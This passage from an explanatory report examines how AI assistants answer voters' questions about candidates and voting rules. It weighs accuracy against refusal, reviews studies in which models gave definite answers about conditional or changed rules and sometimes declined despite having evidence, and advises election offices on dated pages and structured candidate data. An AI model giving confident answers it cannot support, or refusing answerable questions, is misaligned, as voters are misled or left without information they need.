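The Icelandic results allow a rough comparison of this kind. Out of 100 evaluations, the archive would yield about 43 accurate answers that addressed the question and 5 inaccurate ones, compared with about 78 and 14 for web search. By this measure, the archive is better only if an inaccurate answer does more than about four times as much harm as an accurate one does good. The calculation ignores the quality of the sources, and a more current archive would do better.

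A refusal is worth more than 0 if it links to the clerk's list, because the voter can still get the answer. This raises the threshold for answering. A refusal without a link may send the voter to a worse source.

An assistant has to recognise when its evidence is weak to apply any threshold. DeVerna and colleagues let models choose "Not enough information" and checked whether they did so when the matching PolitiFact summary was missing. The models did poorly, often giving a rating without the summary and sometimes declining when they had it. However, the summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, and a model could sometimes have judged a claim correctly without it.

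An assistant can also answer in part. In the Icelandic test, 70% of archive answers included a statement that the material was insufficient, so some apparently gave what the articles covered and noted what was missing. De la Fuente and colleagues, however, found that models frequently gave definite answers about voting rules that were conditional or had recently changed. They recommend that developers train models to express uncertainty in such cases. In Alder County, an assistant that found only the January article could name Brandt, Hale and Dunn as candidates at that time and add that it had not found the final list.

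### What election offices can do

Election offices can make the right answer easier to find. De la Fuente and colleagues advise them to check their websites for stale pages, outdated PDFs and material from past elections, and to make sure AI companies' crawlers can read the current pages. An office that uses a service to block unwanted crawlers may have unintentionally blocked AI search too.

An office cannot always remove old pages, because past results are part of the public record. The Alder County clerk could instead put a notice at the top of the 2022 results giving that election's date and a link to the current candidates. An office could label expired rules the same way. In the experiments with outdated documents, large models handled an old rule much better when the text stated its end date. Search ranking that accounts for dates can also help, but an office doesn't control it.

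States United recommends plain language, consistent web addresses and structured data, which label each piece of information so that software can identify it. For District 4, the clerk could publish a table like this on an ordinary web page and offer the same data as a file:

| Election | Office | District | Candidate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | County Council | 4 | Brandt | On the ballot |
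| November 2026 | County Council | 4 | Hale | On the ballot |
| November 2026 | County Council | 4 | Okafor | On the ballot |
| November 2026 | County Council | 4 | Ruiz | On the ballot |
| November 2026 | County Council | 4 | Dunn | Withdrawn |

Every row names the election and the district, so a model is less likely to copy names from District 14 or from 2022. Keeping Dunn in the table also helps. If the clerk deleted the name, an assistant that read both this page and the January article could not tell whether Dunn had withdrawn or been left out by mistake.

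De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that offices also regularly test AI tools with questions voters are likely to ask, record the mistakes and report them to the developers. States United adds that offices could place accurate explainers in the news, since 15% of the 3,481 links in its second round of tests went to news outlets. It calls this approach plausible but did not test it.

Most of this advice is based on how search works rather than on trials with real election websites. Following it also takes staff time, which small offices may not have. A shared format across a state would spread the work, and data services such as Democracy Works would have less to convert by hand. An office can't remove old candidate lists that other websites have copied, but a dated official page gives an assistant something to check them against.
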